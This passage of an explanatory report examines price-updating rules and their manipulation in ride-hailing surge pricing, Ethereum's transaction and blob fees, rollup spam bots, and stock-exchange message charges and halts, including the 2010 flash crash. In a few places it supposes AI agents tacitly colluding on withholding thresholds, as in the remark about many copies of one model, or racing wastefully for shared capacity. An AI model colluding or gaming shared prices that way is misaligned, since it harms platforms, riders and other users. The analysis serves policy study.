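| 1.5 customers, $10 | $7.50 | $13.33 / $6.67 | $15.00 | Both online or both offline |
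| 1.8 customers, $10 | $9.00 | $14.44 / $11.56 | $18.00 | Both offline |

In the first case, both drivers would earn more if they logged off together, but each could then earn even more by breaking the agreement. In the second, logging off pays only for a driver who trusts the other to do the same. In the third, logging off pays whatever the other driver does, so they don't need an agreement. Manipulation is therefore most tempting when there are nearly enough customers for everyone.

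The table assumes that riders accept any fare. If higher fares drive riders away, logging off is profitable less often, and public transport helps by giving riders an alternative. Capping the surge fee is less reliable. When riders are very sensitive to price, a low cap can encourage drivers to log off, because the smaller surge drives away fewer riders. Uber capped the surge at Reagan National after the news reports, but Schröder and colleagues still found repeated spikes, all of the same height, in the price data they collected there.

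To find out whether this happened elsewhere, they recorded about 28 million Uber price estimates on 137 routes in 59 urban areas in June 2019. They separated slow price changes, which follow traffic, from sudden jumps in the surge fee. At Reagan National in the evening, the jumps had no clear relation to the number of airplane seats arriving. The researchers then looked for other places with equally large and frequent jumps and highlighted six, in Warsaw, Montreal, Chicago, Chennai and New York. The study therefore found a suspicious pattern on only a handful of the 137 routes, and prices alone can't show whether drivers were logging off there.

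### Price cycles and the price floor

Schröder's drivers return and find customers before the fare drops. Yu and colleagues studied what happens when many drivers return at once and the platform lowers the fare gradually. They proved that logging off together can still be a Nash equilibrium, but that it leaves the drivers worse off overall in a busy area with short pickup times.

In their main example, one driver arrives per unit of time, along with five potential riders, who value a trip at anywhere between 0 and 1. At a steady price of 0.8, one rider in five accepts, so every driver gets a trip. Now suppose all drivers log off whenever the price falls to 0.3 and return when it reaches 0.9. The price changes by 0.1 per unit of time:

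1. The drivers log off at 0.3. The platform sees no supply and raises the price for six units of time, while six more drivers arrive and wait.
2. At 0.9 they all log on. The platform now sees far too many drivers and lowers the price for six units of time.
3. The price reaches 0.3 and the cycle starts again.

Twelve drivers arrive in each cycle, but they can carry riders only during the second half of it. To attract 12 riders in that time, the price has to fall well below 0.8. Drivers are paid an average of about 0.53 per trip and spend longer waiting. Their total earnings, after the cost of their time, fall by 78%, and the combined benefit to drivers and riders falls by about half.

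Yet no driver gains by being the only one to leave the cycle. A driver who logs on early is the only one available, so the app assigns distant pickups. A driver who logs off early has to wait for the next peak. Riders come out ahead in the model because those who travel pay less, but the model assumes that riders who find no car leave, whereas real riders might wait.

Yu and colleagues propose a price floor as the remedy. Drivers work for only half of the cycle, so the cycle can continue only if they carry riders at twice the normal rate during that half. In the example, demand doubles when the price falls to 0.6. If the platform never charges less than 0.65, it attracts at most 10.5 riders per cycle for 12 drivers. The leftover drivers accumulate, and the cycle cannot repeat. Any floor between 0.6 and the steady price of 0.8 has this effect.

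A price floor keeps the price from falling as far as it should when there really are too many drivers, and the platform has to know at what price demand doubles. The floor also rules out only cycles in which drivers log on and off at fixed prices, not every scheme they might invent. The alternative is to raise fares so slowly that drivers never gain by waiting for a surge. For drivers who earn $20 an hour, fares would have to rise by less than 33 cents a minute, which Yu and colleagues consider too slow to deal with real shortages.

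Once the drivers have settled on the two prices, they hardly need to communicate, since everyone can see in the app when to act. This should worry anyone planning to use prices with AI agents, because many copies of one model, given the same price, could plausibly settle on similar thresholds without anybody organizing them.

### Drivers' agents that know the rules

Participants can manipulate a price more easily when they know how it works. Under an EU directive, member states have until December 2026 to make platforms explain, in plain language, the main factors in their automated decisions. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated what might happen if drivers gave these explanations to AI agents.

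Wang and Fielbaum simulated a day in Manhattan with 500 drivers and 52,461 ride requests drawn from taxi records. A language model called Jev made each driver's decisions, with instructions to maximize that driver's net income. Drivers could accept or refuse rides, move to another zone unpaid, or accept a paid offer to relocate. They compared two policies for making these offers. Under the reactive policy, the platform pays idle drivers to go where it has just lost requests. Under the anticipatory policy, the platform forecasts demand and makes an offer only if it expects the move to bring in more commission than it costs.

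| | Reactive policy | Anticipatory policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offers declined, rules hidden | 78% | 81% |
| Offers declined, rules disclosed | 25% | 27% |
| Platform's daily profit, rules hidden | $148,000 | $151,000 |
| Platform's daily profit, rules disclosed | $142,600 | $151,300 |
| Change in daily income per driver after disclosure | −$2.80 | +$4.70 |

The agents reacted to the rules in almost the same way under both policies, but only the reactive platform lost money. While its rules were hidden, many agents turned down its offers but drove to the same places anyway, so the platform got those moves without paying for them. Once the agents knew the rules, they accepted the payments. The extra payments brought in no extra commission, partly because many agents reached the busy zones late in the evening, after demand had passed. The anticipatory policy made fewer and cheaper offers,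 which brought in about as much as they cost.

The income changes are tiny compared with the more than $500 a day that drivers earned. The choice of policy mattered more when only 100 of the 500 drivers used an agent. Under the reactive policy, those 100 earned $7 to $21 a day more than they would have by following the platform's instructions, while the other drivers lost about $3 to $5 each. Under the anticipatory policy, the 100 gained about $90 each and the others gained slightly too, because the agents found passengers the platform would have missed.

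The profit result may not hold for other models. In a smaller test with ten drivers, disclosure under the reactive policy lowered the platform's profit when Jev made the decisions but raised it when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 did. Wang and Fielbaum attribute the difference to how often each model moved drivers around on its own. The city simulation used only Jev, so disclosure might have raised profit there too with another model.

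The study also provides little evidence about drivers logging off to trigger a surge. It tested paid relocation offers, and its agents had no way to go offline. They could still have withheld supply by refusing rides, but they almost never did, even though they had correctly answered every question about the rules, including how refusals affect fares. That is mildly reassuring about agents acting alone, since a driver who refuses a ride loses it and shares any higher fare with everyone nearby. But collusion usually depends on learning, over many rounds, that withholding supply is profitable if others do the same. These agents had no chance to learn that, because their only memory was a short history in each prompt and they could not talk to each other.

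## Ethereum's automatic transaction fee

Ethereum, a public computing network, sets its transaction fee by a published rule that its software applies every 12 seconds, without anyone deciding the price. Ride-hailing companies, by contrast, can change their pricing rules at will. Ethereum's rule closely matches textbook price updating, and many of the users who respond to the price are programs.

Ethereum runs on thousands of computers, called nodes, that process the same transactions and keep the same records. A transaction can be a simple payment or can run a program, such as an exchange for digital currencies. Block producers gather transactions into blocks. Slower nodes would fall behind if the blocks were too large, so block space is a limited computing resource that users share. Ethereum measures use of this space in gas, a unit that covers computation, data and storage. A simple payment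 uses 21,000 gas, and as of October 2026 a block could hold at most 60 million.

Automated traders compete hard for block space, because the profit from a price difference between two exchanges usually goes to whoever trades first. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, Roughgarden (2020) cites evidence that a growing share of fees came from users paying for special treatment of their transactions, such as first place in a block.

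Until August 2021, Ethereum users bid for space in each block, and block producers picked the highest bids. In early 2019, fees were typically about 2 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether, Ethereum's currency), but they sometimes reached 50 and had once passed 200. In *EIP 1559*, Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019) argued that these swings made no sense, since processing one more transaction takes the network about the same work on any day. They proposed replacing most of the bidding with a calculated price, the base fee.

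### The base-fee rule

After each block, the software updates the base fee:

new fee = old fee × (1 + 1/8 × (gas used − target) / target)

The target for each block is half the maximum, or 30 million gas. A full block raises the fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and one that uses 45 million gas raises it by 6.25%. Six full blocks in a row, which take 72 seconds, multiply the fee by 1.125⁶, or 2.03, slightly more than doubling it. Twenty in a row, which take four minutes, raise it more than tenfold.

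The target is a soft limit, enforced only through the price. A block may exceed it, which is harmless if later blocks fall below it, because the target mainly protects against slow problems such as the growth of stored data. The maximum is a hard limit, and nodes reject any larger block.

Setting the target block size at half the maximum also makes excess demand measurable, because it shows up as larger blocks. Ethereum records only the transactions that get into a block, so if the target were the maximum, a full block would look the same whether the fee was right or far too low. The Texas grid had a similar problem in 2021, when measured demand left out customers who had been disconnected. If demand exceeds Ethereum's maximum, users compete by adding tips to the base fee until the base fee rises enough to bring demand back within the limit.

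Someone could still cheaply fill every block for a short time, but keeping this up would quickly become unaffordable. Wu's *Demand Model with Elasticities for Ethereum State, Data, and Execution* reports a median base fee of 0.107 gwei for February–May 2026. At that starting fee and an illustrative ether price of $2,000, the first full block would cost about $13. Ten minutes of full blocks would cost about $37,000, and twenty minutes more than $13 million.

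*The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026) turns this into a way of choosing the rule's settings. The operator picks a period, a level of average use over that period that would be too high, and a sum that nobody could plausibly spend, then works out the cheapest way to reach that level. In the simplest version of the rule, the cheapest way is to stay idle until the fee falls to its minimum, use exactly the target for as long as possible, and save the excess for a burst at the end. The settings are safe if even this plan costs more than the chosen sum. Unlike a stability calculation, this calculation doesn't require knowing the users' elasticity.

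Berger and colleagues also analyze a design with two targets, which Robinhood Chain uses. The slow target limits the growth of stored data, and the fast one protects the nodes' processing capacity. With settings similar to the chain's, the slow target is 10 million gas per second and the fast one is 60 million. Sustained use of 11 million gas per second raises the price by about 10% a day, while use of 72 million doubles it in about 42 seconds.

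### Chaotic fees and steady averages

The usual stability condition for price updating implies that the base fee settles if the elasticity of demand is below 16. Wu estimates the elasticity of total demand, measured over several weeks, at only 0.09 to 0.25. But demand can be far more elastic from one block to the next, especially if many programs have nearly the same maximum price.

Suppose there is always enough demand to fill a block, but no user will pay more than 100 gwei. At a fee of 95 the block is full, so the fee rises to 106.9. The next block is empty, so the fee falls to 93.5. The fee then moves to 105.2 and 92.1, and never settles. *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market* (2021) showed that the fee can become chaotic under some conditions, and *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon* (2021) found alternating full and empty blocks on Ethereum itself.

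Average use still stays close to the target. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 9/8 × 7/8, or 63/64, so each pair lowers it slightly. To keep the fee near 100, 53.1% of blocks have to be full, which puts average use 6.3% above the target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that this is the worst case. Long-run average use lies between the target and about 6.3% above it, whatever users are willing to pay, provided there is enough demand.

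Actual use fits this range. Leonardos and colleagues found that blocks averaged 2.9% above the target at first and 2.0% above it after Ethereum changed how it selects block producers in 2022. In Wu's data for early 2026, the average was 30.37 million gas, or 1.2% above the target. In theory, an exponential version of the rule, in which equal rises and falls cancel exactly, would remove this small excess.

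### Waiting times and fee levels after 2021

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of EIP-1559*, found that the new rule made Ethereum easier to use by shortening waiting times and narrowing the differences between what users in the same block paid. It had only a small effect on the level of fees, and waits were still longer when the price of ether was volatile. The researchers also confirmed that larger blocks make producers more likely to publish competing blocks at the same time.

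Roughgarden had predicted that fees would stay high, because no pricing rule can make scarce capacity cheap. Adding capacity can lower fees. Wu compared the weeks before and after Ethereum's capacity increases in 2025. A 20% increase in February came with an 88% drop in the median base fee, and a 25% increase in July came with a 59% drop. Changes in demand may explain part of these drops, but one would expect large price movements when demand is so inelastic.

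### Why Ethereum destroys the fee

Ethereum removes the base fee from circulation, or "burns" it, which benefits everyone who holds ether by making the remaining ether scarcer. Block producers keep only the tips and a fixed reward for each block.

Roughgarden shows that the base fee would stop working if producers kept it, because they could undo it with private refunds. Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei and a user will pay only 60. The user pays 100 in public and the producer secretly returns 40. Both gain, and users would again bid against each other as they did before 2021. Because Ethereum burns the fee, the producer would lose 40 on this deal. Burning only half the fee would not help much, since the fee would settle at about twice the level, with producers and users sharing the unburned half.

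Producers who kept the fee could also push it up. In one of Roughgarden's examples, demand is 20 million gas per block at a fee of zero and falls by 150,000 for each gwei added. Demand meets the target of 12.5 million gas at 50 gwei, which brings in 0.625 ether per block. At 66.7 gwei, users want only 10 million gas but pay 0.667 ether in total. Producers can hold the fee there by adding 2.5 million gas of fake transactions to each block to meet the target. The fakes cost nothing if producers pay the fee to themselves, and outsiders would struggle to detect them. If the fee were burned, the fakes would cost producers 0.167 ether per block, and the higher fee would earn them nothing.

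Any operator that both controls access to a resource and keeps the revenue has a similar temptation. As an alternative to burning fees, Roughgarden considers sharing them among the producers of many later blocks, which breaks the link between a producer's choices and its income in much the same way.

### Lowering the fee with empty blocks

Burning gives producers the opposite incentive, to push the base fee down so that users can pay more in tips. Roughgarden describes what a group that controlled all block production could do:

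1. It publishes empty blocks until the base fee is close to zero. Starting from 10 gwei, 35 empty blocks would bring the fee below 0.1 in seven minutes.
2. It then never exceeds the target, so the fee stays there. Users have to compete for the limited space through tips, which the producers keep.

A group with just over half of the network's mining power could have done the same under the system in use in 2020. But any member could earn more by filling its own block to the maximum and collecting all the tips, while the resulting rise in the base fee would hurt the whole group. Roughgarden expected this temptation to break up such a cartel.

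A producer with two turns in a row might be able to profit from lowering the base fee without a cartel. Suppose the base fee is 10 gwei, tips are 0.1 gwei, and users want 30 million gas per block. If the producer leaves its first block empty, it gives up 0.003 ether in tips and the base fee falls to 8.75 gwei. The waiting users would still have paid 10 gwei, so if the producer can persuade them to pay half of the 1.25 gwei difference as extra tips on 30 million gas, it gains 0.019 ether.

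Roughgarden assumed that the same producer would get consecutive turns too rarely to matter, whereas *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism* (2023) studied producers who plan across several blocks. The assumption also looks weaker now that a few companies assemble most of Ethereum's blocks, as Ghasemlu notes in *Demand Under a Mechanical Price* (2026). Berger and colleagues cite an analysis in which the expected profit from manipulation rises with how fast the price adjusts, so a faster rule deters overuse but also rewards manipulation.

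It isn't clear whether producers have done this. Average use has stayed above the target, which is strong evidence against a lasting cartel but weak evidence about occasional manipulation over two blocks. The incentive has also been small recently. At the median fee of early 2026, the total base fee from a block at the target was worth about $6, with ether again at $2,000.

### Trading bots on cheap networks

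Many users have moved to rollups, secondary networks that process transactions themselves and store a compressed record on Ethereum. Fees on rollups can be as low as a cent, and many rollups use a version of the base-fee rule. *MEV and the Limits of Scaling*, from the Ethereum trading-infrastructure company Flashbots, found that trading bots were filling much of this cheap capacity with failed searches for maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available from adding or reordering transactions.

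The bots look for price differences between exchanges. On most rollups they can't see other people's transactions before a block appears, and by then a rival has usually taken the opportunity. So they send transactions without knowing whether there is a profitable trade to make. Each transaction checks prices on several exchanges while it runs, trades if there is a profit, and otherwise stops. One bot on Base, a large rollup, sent about 350 failed attempts for every success and used about 132 million gas per success. In the successful trade that Flashbots examined, the bot made 12 cents and paid 2 cents in fees.

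Failed searches used about 57% of the gas on another rollup, OP Mainnet, but accounted for only 9% of the fees. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base increased its throughput by 11 million gas per second, and the bots used almost all of the increase. Two operators made more than 80% of Base's failed searches. Flashbots counted a transaction as a failed search if it checked exchange prices at least four times and transferred nothing, a test that bots could easily evade.

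Flashbots is developing the auctions it recommends as a solution, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. Other research finds a smaller but still large effect. Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026) report in *Blockspace Under Pressure* that such spam sometimes uses more than half of the gas on major rollups. Category Labs' summary of the paper puts the share at about a quarter on Base and Arbitrum throughout 2025.

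The theory in *Timing Games* explains why extra capacity attracts so many attempts. Competing bots keep making attempts until their costs use up the expected profit, so the number of attempts is roughly the value of the opportunity divided by the cost of one attempt. If a price difference is worth 12 cents and an attempt costs 0.03 cents, the bots will make about 400 attempts. If more capacity halves the fee, they will make about 800.

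The base fee still keeps total use within the limit here, but it no longer directs capacity to the most valuable uses. In the example with three agents sharing 16 units, each agent's value depended only on its own use. A bot's attempt, by contrast, is valuable mostly because it might beat another bot to the same prize, so 400 attempts create hardly more value than one. AI agents racing for the same opportunities could waste shared capacity in the same way.

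The trade itself needs only about 200,000 gas. A minimum charge per attempt, like the message charges on some stock exchanges, would reduce the waste but also raise costs for ordinary users. Flashbots instead proposes letting bots see pending transactions inside secure hardware and bid directly for a place in the block.

### The blob fee and its floor

Rollups store their records on Ethereum in blobs, 128-kilobyte packages of data that nodes keep for about 18 days. Since March 2024, blobs have had their own target and fee, and the fee rises and falls with the accumulated excess over the target. At first, the fee's only lower limit was 1 wei, a billionth of a gwei, per unit of data. At that price a blob costs far less than a millionth of a cent. Ghasemlu found that the fee was at this minimum in 25% of blocks up to May 2025 and in 49% from then until December.

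Blobs were never free, because the transaction that carries them also pays the ordinary base fee. Data Always, in *Understanding Minimum Blob Base Fees*, put this cost at between $0.10 and $3.00 per blob. Elowsson, Adams and D'Amato (2025) explain in *EIP-7918* that the blob fee kept falling because of this cost. Once the blob fee was a tiny part of the total, lowering it further attracted no more users, so use stayed below the target and the rule kept lowering the fee. When demand returned, the fee needed more than an hour of nearly full blocks to get back to a useful level. Until then, rollups sometimes had to outbid each other through tips.

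Idle capacity has a shadow price of zero, so a price near zero isn't a failure in itself. The weakness was the fee's slow recovery. Ghasemlu tracked 5.4 million blob transactions and found that in the first period, those sent while the fee was at its minimum missed only about one block on average, while those sent just after a full block, with the fee above its minimum, missed more than two.

EIP-7918, which took effect on December 3, 2025, stops the blob fee from falling once it is below about one-sixteenth of the base fee for the same amount of gas. The blob fee hasn't returned to 1 wei since. But Ethereum also raised the blob target from 6 to 14 per block within about a month, and use then averaged only 30% of the target. From January to September 2026, the floor kept the fee from falling in 87% of blocks, and rollups paid less than half a cent per blob. Ghasemlu estimates that the floor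 discouraged very little worthwhile use, at a total cost of at most about $8,000 over 296 days. The floor is mainly meant to make the fee respond faster when demand surges, but this has had little testing.

Even a substantial blob fee had only a modest effect on demand. When Ethereum doubled the blob target in May 2025, the fee fell from about $1.40 per blob to almost nothing, and rollups bought only 24% more blobs. Ghasemlu estimates the elasticity at about 0.2 and treats this as an upper bound, because a rise in the price of ether the next day may also have increased activity. With demand this inelastic, the fee mainly cost rollups money. They paid $14.8 million in the first 14 months, two-thirds of it in the two quarters when capacity was full.

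Agents can learn little from a price that never changes. In *Do Rollups Self-Organize?* (2026), learning programs represented five large rollups. At realistic rates, they used about 1.3 blobs per block against a target of 3, so the fee stayed at its minimum and the best strategy was to post every time. The researchers had to multiply demand to test the agents properly.

### One fee for several resources

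Apart from blobs, Ethereum still charges a single base fee for resources with different limits. Nodes have to handle execution and data within seconds, while newly created records, known as state, accumulate on every node's disk. *More Meters or More Prices?* (Wu, Leonardos and colleagues, 2026) uses a small example to show why one fee can't manage both kinds of limit.

Execution and state each have a target of 2 gas per block, and whichever is more congested determines the shared fee. At a fee of b, users want b^(−1/4) gas of execution and 2b^(−1/2) gas of state.

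| Fee | Execution used | State used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared fee of 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shared fee of 1/16 | 2 | 8 |
| 1/16 for execution, 1 for state | 2 | 2 |

The shared fee has to stay at 1 to keep state within its target, which leaves half of the execution target unused. Only separate fees can fill both targets, and the computing allocation studied by Agrawal and colleagues needed one price for each type of hardware for the same reason.

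Ethereum's next planned upgrade, Glamsterdam, would raise the block limit to 200 million gas and measure state separately, but keep a single fee. Another proposal, EIP-7999, would set separate fees for execution, data and state. Wu, Leonardos and colleagues simulated both approaches at higher capacities. When state set the shared fee, a lasting 10% rise in demand for state cut execution by about 3.4%, even though demand for execution had not fallen. Changing how state was measured could align the execution and state targets when demand was constant, but not when it varied from block to block. At similarly low congestion, separate fees allowed 4% to 34% more execution than a shared fee.

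The resources still partly depend on each other even with separate fees, because executing a transaction also produces data that nodes have to send to each other. In simulations with a high data target, blocks often reached the data limit and left out execution that would otherwise have fit.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Ethereum has never changed the prices of these resources separately. The simulations have to assume that demand for each resource depends only on its own price. They also assume that demand for state keeps growing as the fee falls. In Wu's related model, state would have to reach 3.4 times its early-2026 level to determine the fee at a limit of 200 million gas. If state could only double, execution and data would determine the fee, and state would remain below its target.

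## Message charges and trading halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges, like the cheap networks built on Ethereum, process far more attempts to trade than actual trades. Every new order, change and cancellation is a message that the exchange must handle and the market's supervisor must check for abuse. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) reports that US markets produced about 5 million trades and price quotes a day in 2000, and up to that many a second at peak times in 2012.

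Many of these messages are hard to price because they are useful to other people. They come largely from algorithms that act as market makers, offering to buy a share at, say, $19.99 and to sell it at $20.01. The gap between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread, is the market maker's income. When news arrives, a market maker has to change its offers before someone else trades at the old price. Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, found that fast market makers in Canada completed only about 3% of the orders they placed.

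### Canada's charge per message

The Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), which supervised the country's stock trading, recovered its costs from the industry. Until March 2012 its fees depended on trading volume. From April 1 it charged for each trade and each message, with the message charge covering the cost of its surveillance computers. In the first month the charges were about 0.022 Canadian cents per message and 5.5 cents per trade.

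IIROC calculated the charge per message by dividing a roughly fixed cost by the number of messages. With costs of $850,000 a month and 3.3 billion messages, the charge would be about 0.026 cents. If traffic doubled, it would fall to 0.013 cents, whereas Ethereum's fee would rise. The Canadian charge therefore divided IIROC's costs among traders and was not a shadow price. Traders also didn't know the price until the month was over.

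Malinova and colleagues compared trading in 248 large Canadian companies between March and April 2012, using records that identified each account. They classified 94 of 3,516 accounts as message-intensive because they were in the top 5% in February for both total messages and messages per trade. Those 94 accounts were responsible for almost all of the reduction in messages.

| Messages per day | March | April |
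| --- | --- | --- |
| 94 message-intensive accounts | 16.9 million | 11.6 million |
| All other accounts | 3.1 million | 3.0 million |
| Total | 20.0 million | 14.6 million |

The response was large given how small the charge was. The average message-intensive account sent 250,000 messages a day, which would have cost about $55. Malinova and colleagues think uncertainty explains the response, since nobody knew in advance how high the charge would be, and it could have been much higher for the remaining firms if a few large ones had left.

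The message charge probably wasn't the only cause of the drop. April was a quieter month, with 10% fewer trades and 24% less money changing hands, so message traffic would have fallen somewhat anyway. The charge per trade also rose, from about 2.2 cents to 5.5 cents for a typical order of 200 shares. For an account making 5,000 trades a day, that added $165 a day, three times the cost of its messages. But the message-intensive accounts began cutting back in the last days of March, just before the new fees took effect, and US message traffic showed no notable drop. Comparing the three months before the change with the three months after, Korajczyk and Murphy found that fast traders placed 21% fewer orders and made 15% fewer trades.

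### What the charge did to trading costs

A market maker that updates its offers less often is more likely to trade at an outdated price, so it protects itself by widening the spread between its buy and sell offers. Malinova and colleagues found that spreads rose by 9%. Buying $10,000 of shares immediately had cost about $6 more than buying at the midpoint between the two offers, and this extra cost rose by roughly 35 to 50 cents. Market makers didn't profit from the wider spreads, because prices now moved further against them after each trade.

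The effect on small investors is less certain. In the 2013 draft, the spreads they paid did not clearly change, but they lost more on orders they left open for others to accept. Korajczyk and Murphy report that a 2018 version of the study found that these spreads rose significantly, by 0.9 basis points (0.009%). Both versions suggest that small investors were worse off.

Some large investors gained. A fund that wants to buy $10 million of a company's shares usually splits the purchase into many small orders, so as not to push up the price. Fast traders can detect the pattern and raise their offers or buy ahead of the remaining orders. If changing orders is expensive, they do this less. Korajczyk and Murphy studied about 1.2 million institutional trades, and their main estimates imply that the charge changed the cost of a trade by

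3.0 − 0.98 × log(trade size / $100,000) basis points

A $500,000 trade cost about $70 more, while a $10 million trade cost about $1,500 less. The break-even size was about $2.1 million. Only 7% of the institutional trades were larger, but they made up about 45% of the money traded. The savings were greatest for investors whose past trades had been the most profitable. Since many large investors are pension and mutual funds, some of the benefit may have reached ordinary savers.

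The charge eased the load on IIROC's computers but reduced liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. The lost liquidity was probably worth more than the reduced load. The surveillance computers cost less than $1 million a month, while an extra 0.35 basis points on the roughly $3.6 billion traded each day in the companies studied would be about $2.6 million a month. That figure is probably too high, because the busiest stocks have narrow spreads that may have risen less, and some of the money only moved from one trader to another. Still, a charge based only on processing costs doesn't account for what a market maker's offers are worth to everyone else.

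### Penalties for excess orders in Italy and Norway

The Milan stock exchange introduced a more targeted charge in April 2012, at the request of Italy's regulators. It applied only to firms that placed more than 100 orders per trade in a day. Each order above that level cost 1 euro cent, rising to 2 cents above 500 orders per trade and 2.5 cents above 1,000, up to a maximum of €1,000 a day.

Suppose a firm makes 200 trades in a day. Its first 20,000 orders are free, the next 80,000 cost €800, and another 10,000 bring it to the maximum daily charge. Further orders that day are free, so the charge gives the heaviest users no reason to stop. Yet average orders per trade fell from between 30 and 200 to 10 or fewer. In *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, Friederich and Payne (2015) suspect that the few firms affected feared tougher rules if they ignored the penalty.

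Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks in other European countries. Spreads did not change, but the number of shares on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and by about 30% at the five best price levels. A series of trades moved prices about 45% more than before. Liquidity also fell when they counted all exchanges together, so trading had not just moved to rival exchanges.

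In 2013 Italy added a tax on orders that a trader changes or cancels within half a second, once these make up more than 60% of the trader's orders. The rate was 0.02% of the order's value, so cancelling a €10,000 order cost €2, or 80 times the highest Milan penalty. The tax's effect is hard to isolate because Italy began taxing share purchases in the same year. Capelle-Blancard (2015) concluded in *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* that neither the Milan penalty nor the 2013 transaction taxes had a meaningful impact. This conflicts with Friederich and Payne's finding on the penalty.

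The Oslo exchange seems to have avoided the trade-off. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2017), in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that the exchange's penalty lowered the number of orders per trade, while spreads and the quantity of shares on offer stayed about the same. They attribute this to the penalty's design, which encouraged traders to keep supplying liquidity. A similar charge on AI agents would have to distinguish requests that only add load from those that also help other users.

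### The crash of May 6, 2010

Message charges are meant to protect computers from overload. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the market ran out of buyers even though the computers kept running. US share prices plunged within minutes and soon recovered most of the loss. The official account is *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It centers on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and was then worth about $55,000.

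1. At 2:32 p.m., an investment fund began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
2. For about nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the early selling.
3. Over the next three minutes they sold what they had bought. This raised trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster.
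4. For about 90 seconds they passed contracts back and forth among themselves, because few other buyers remained.
5. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where E-minis trade, automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers then returned and the price began to recover.

The fund's algorithm used trading volume to judge how much the market could absorb. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm tried to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts around until volume reached 30,000, it tried to sell 2,700, even though no new buyers had appeared. When the fund had earlier sold a similar number of contracts with attention to price and time, the sale took more than five hours.

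### The dispute over causes

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, out of about 80,000 sold by all investors who were selling for longer than a few minutes. Buyers of the same kind had taken only about 50,000. Short-term traders had to absorb the other 30,000, but high-frequency traders are rarely willing to hold more than a few thousand between them. Other short-term traders bought futures and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

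Researchers still disagree about what turned heavy selling into a crash. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not start the crash but made it worse. As Korajczyk and Murphy summarize their work, these traders tended to take outdated offers just before the price moved and then post offers at the new price. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that one-sided trading had been driving market makers away well before the fund's sale. Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed the measure behind that argument, finding that the measure peaked only after the crash.

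Manipulation may also have contributed to the crash of May 6, 2010. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, over large sell orders that he placed and cancelled before anyone could accept them. Such orders make it look as though more people want to sell than do. Sarao pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders mattered is still disputed. A cancellation tax might make this tactic more expensive, though honest market makers would also pay it when they update their offers.

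### Why a pause helped when a lower price did not

On May 6, the falling price led to more selling and fewer buyers for a few minutes, so it did not restore balance. The fund's algorithm sold regardless of price, and high-frequency traders responded to losses by selling. Investors who might have bought needed time to check whether bad news explained the fall, and some automated systems stopped trading when prices moved too far. Updating the price faster would not have helped, because it was already changing much faster than most buyers could respond.

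The pause kept the price from falling while buyers returned. CME's system pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders threatens to push the price beyond a set range. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, while the price was rising, so the price did not need that seller to stop before it could recover. This supports the view that the market mainly lacked buyers, and that a few seconds were enough for some to return. But this is one event, and the price might have recovered without the pause.

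The pause also did not protect individual shares, which had no equivalent safeguard. Some fell to a cent while the E-mini was already recovering, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke.

Halts can also cause panic. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Each time the market reopened after the first halt, investors rushed to sell before the second. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended it.

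### Charges and halts in 2026

In Canada, the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), IIROC's successor, still divides the computing costs of surveillance among dealers by the number of messages they send, according to its *Fee Model*. A draft for July 2027 would also charge some crypto exchanges this way. EY's *Italian Parliament approves 2026 Budget Law with tax measures affecting banks* (2026) reports that Italy's cancellation tax doubled to 0.04% on January 1, so cancelling a €10,000 order can now cost €4.

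US regulators have relied mainly on halts. In June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a stock on every exchange for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Price bands later replaced this rule. For most large companies, trades during most of the day must stay within 5% of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the price is stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The SEC made this system permanent in 2019.

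A separate rule stops all trading across the US stock market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. Trading stops again at 13%, and a 20% fall closes the market until the next day. Exchanges used the 7% halt four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic.

The European Union combines several of these methods. Since 2018 it has required exchanges to be able to halt trading during sharp price moves and to limit how many unexecuted orders a firm sends per trade. Firms that use trading algorithms must test them and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. In the United States, brokers must check orders against preset hard limits before sending them to an exchange, which can also stop a faulty algorithm.

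## Markets for computing capacity

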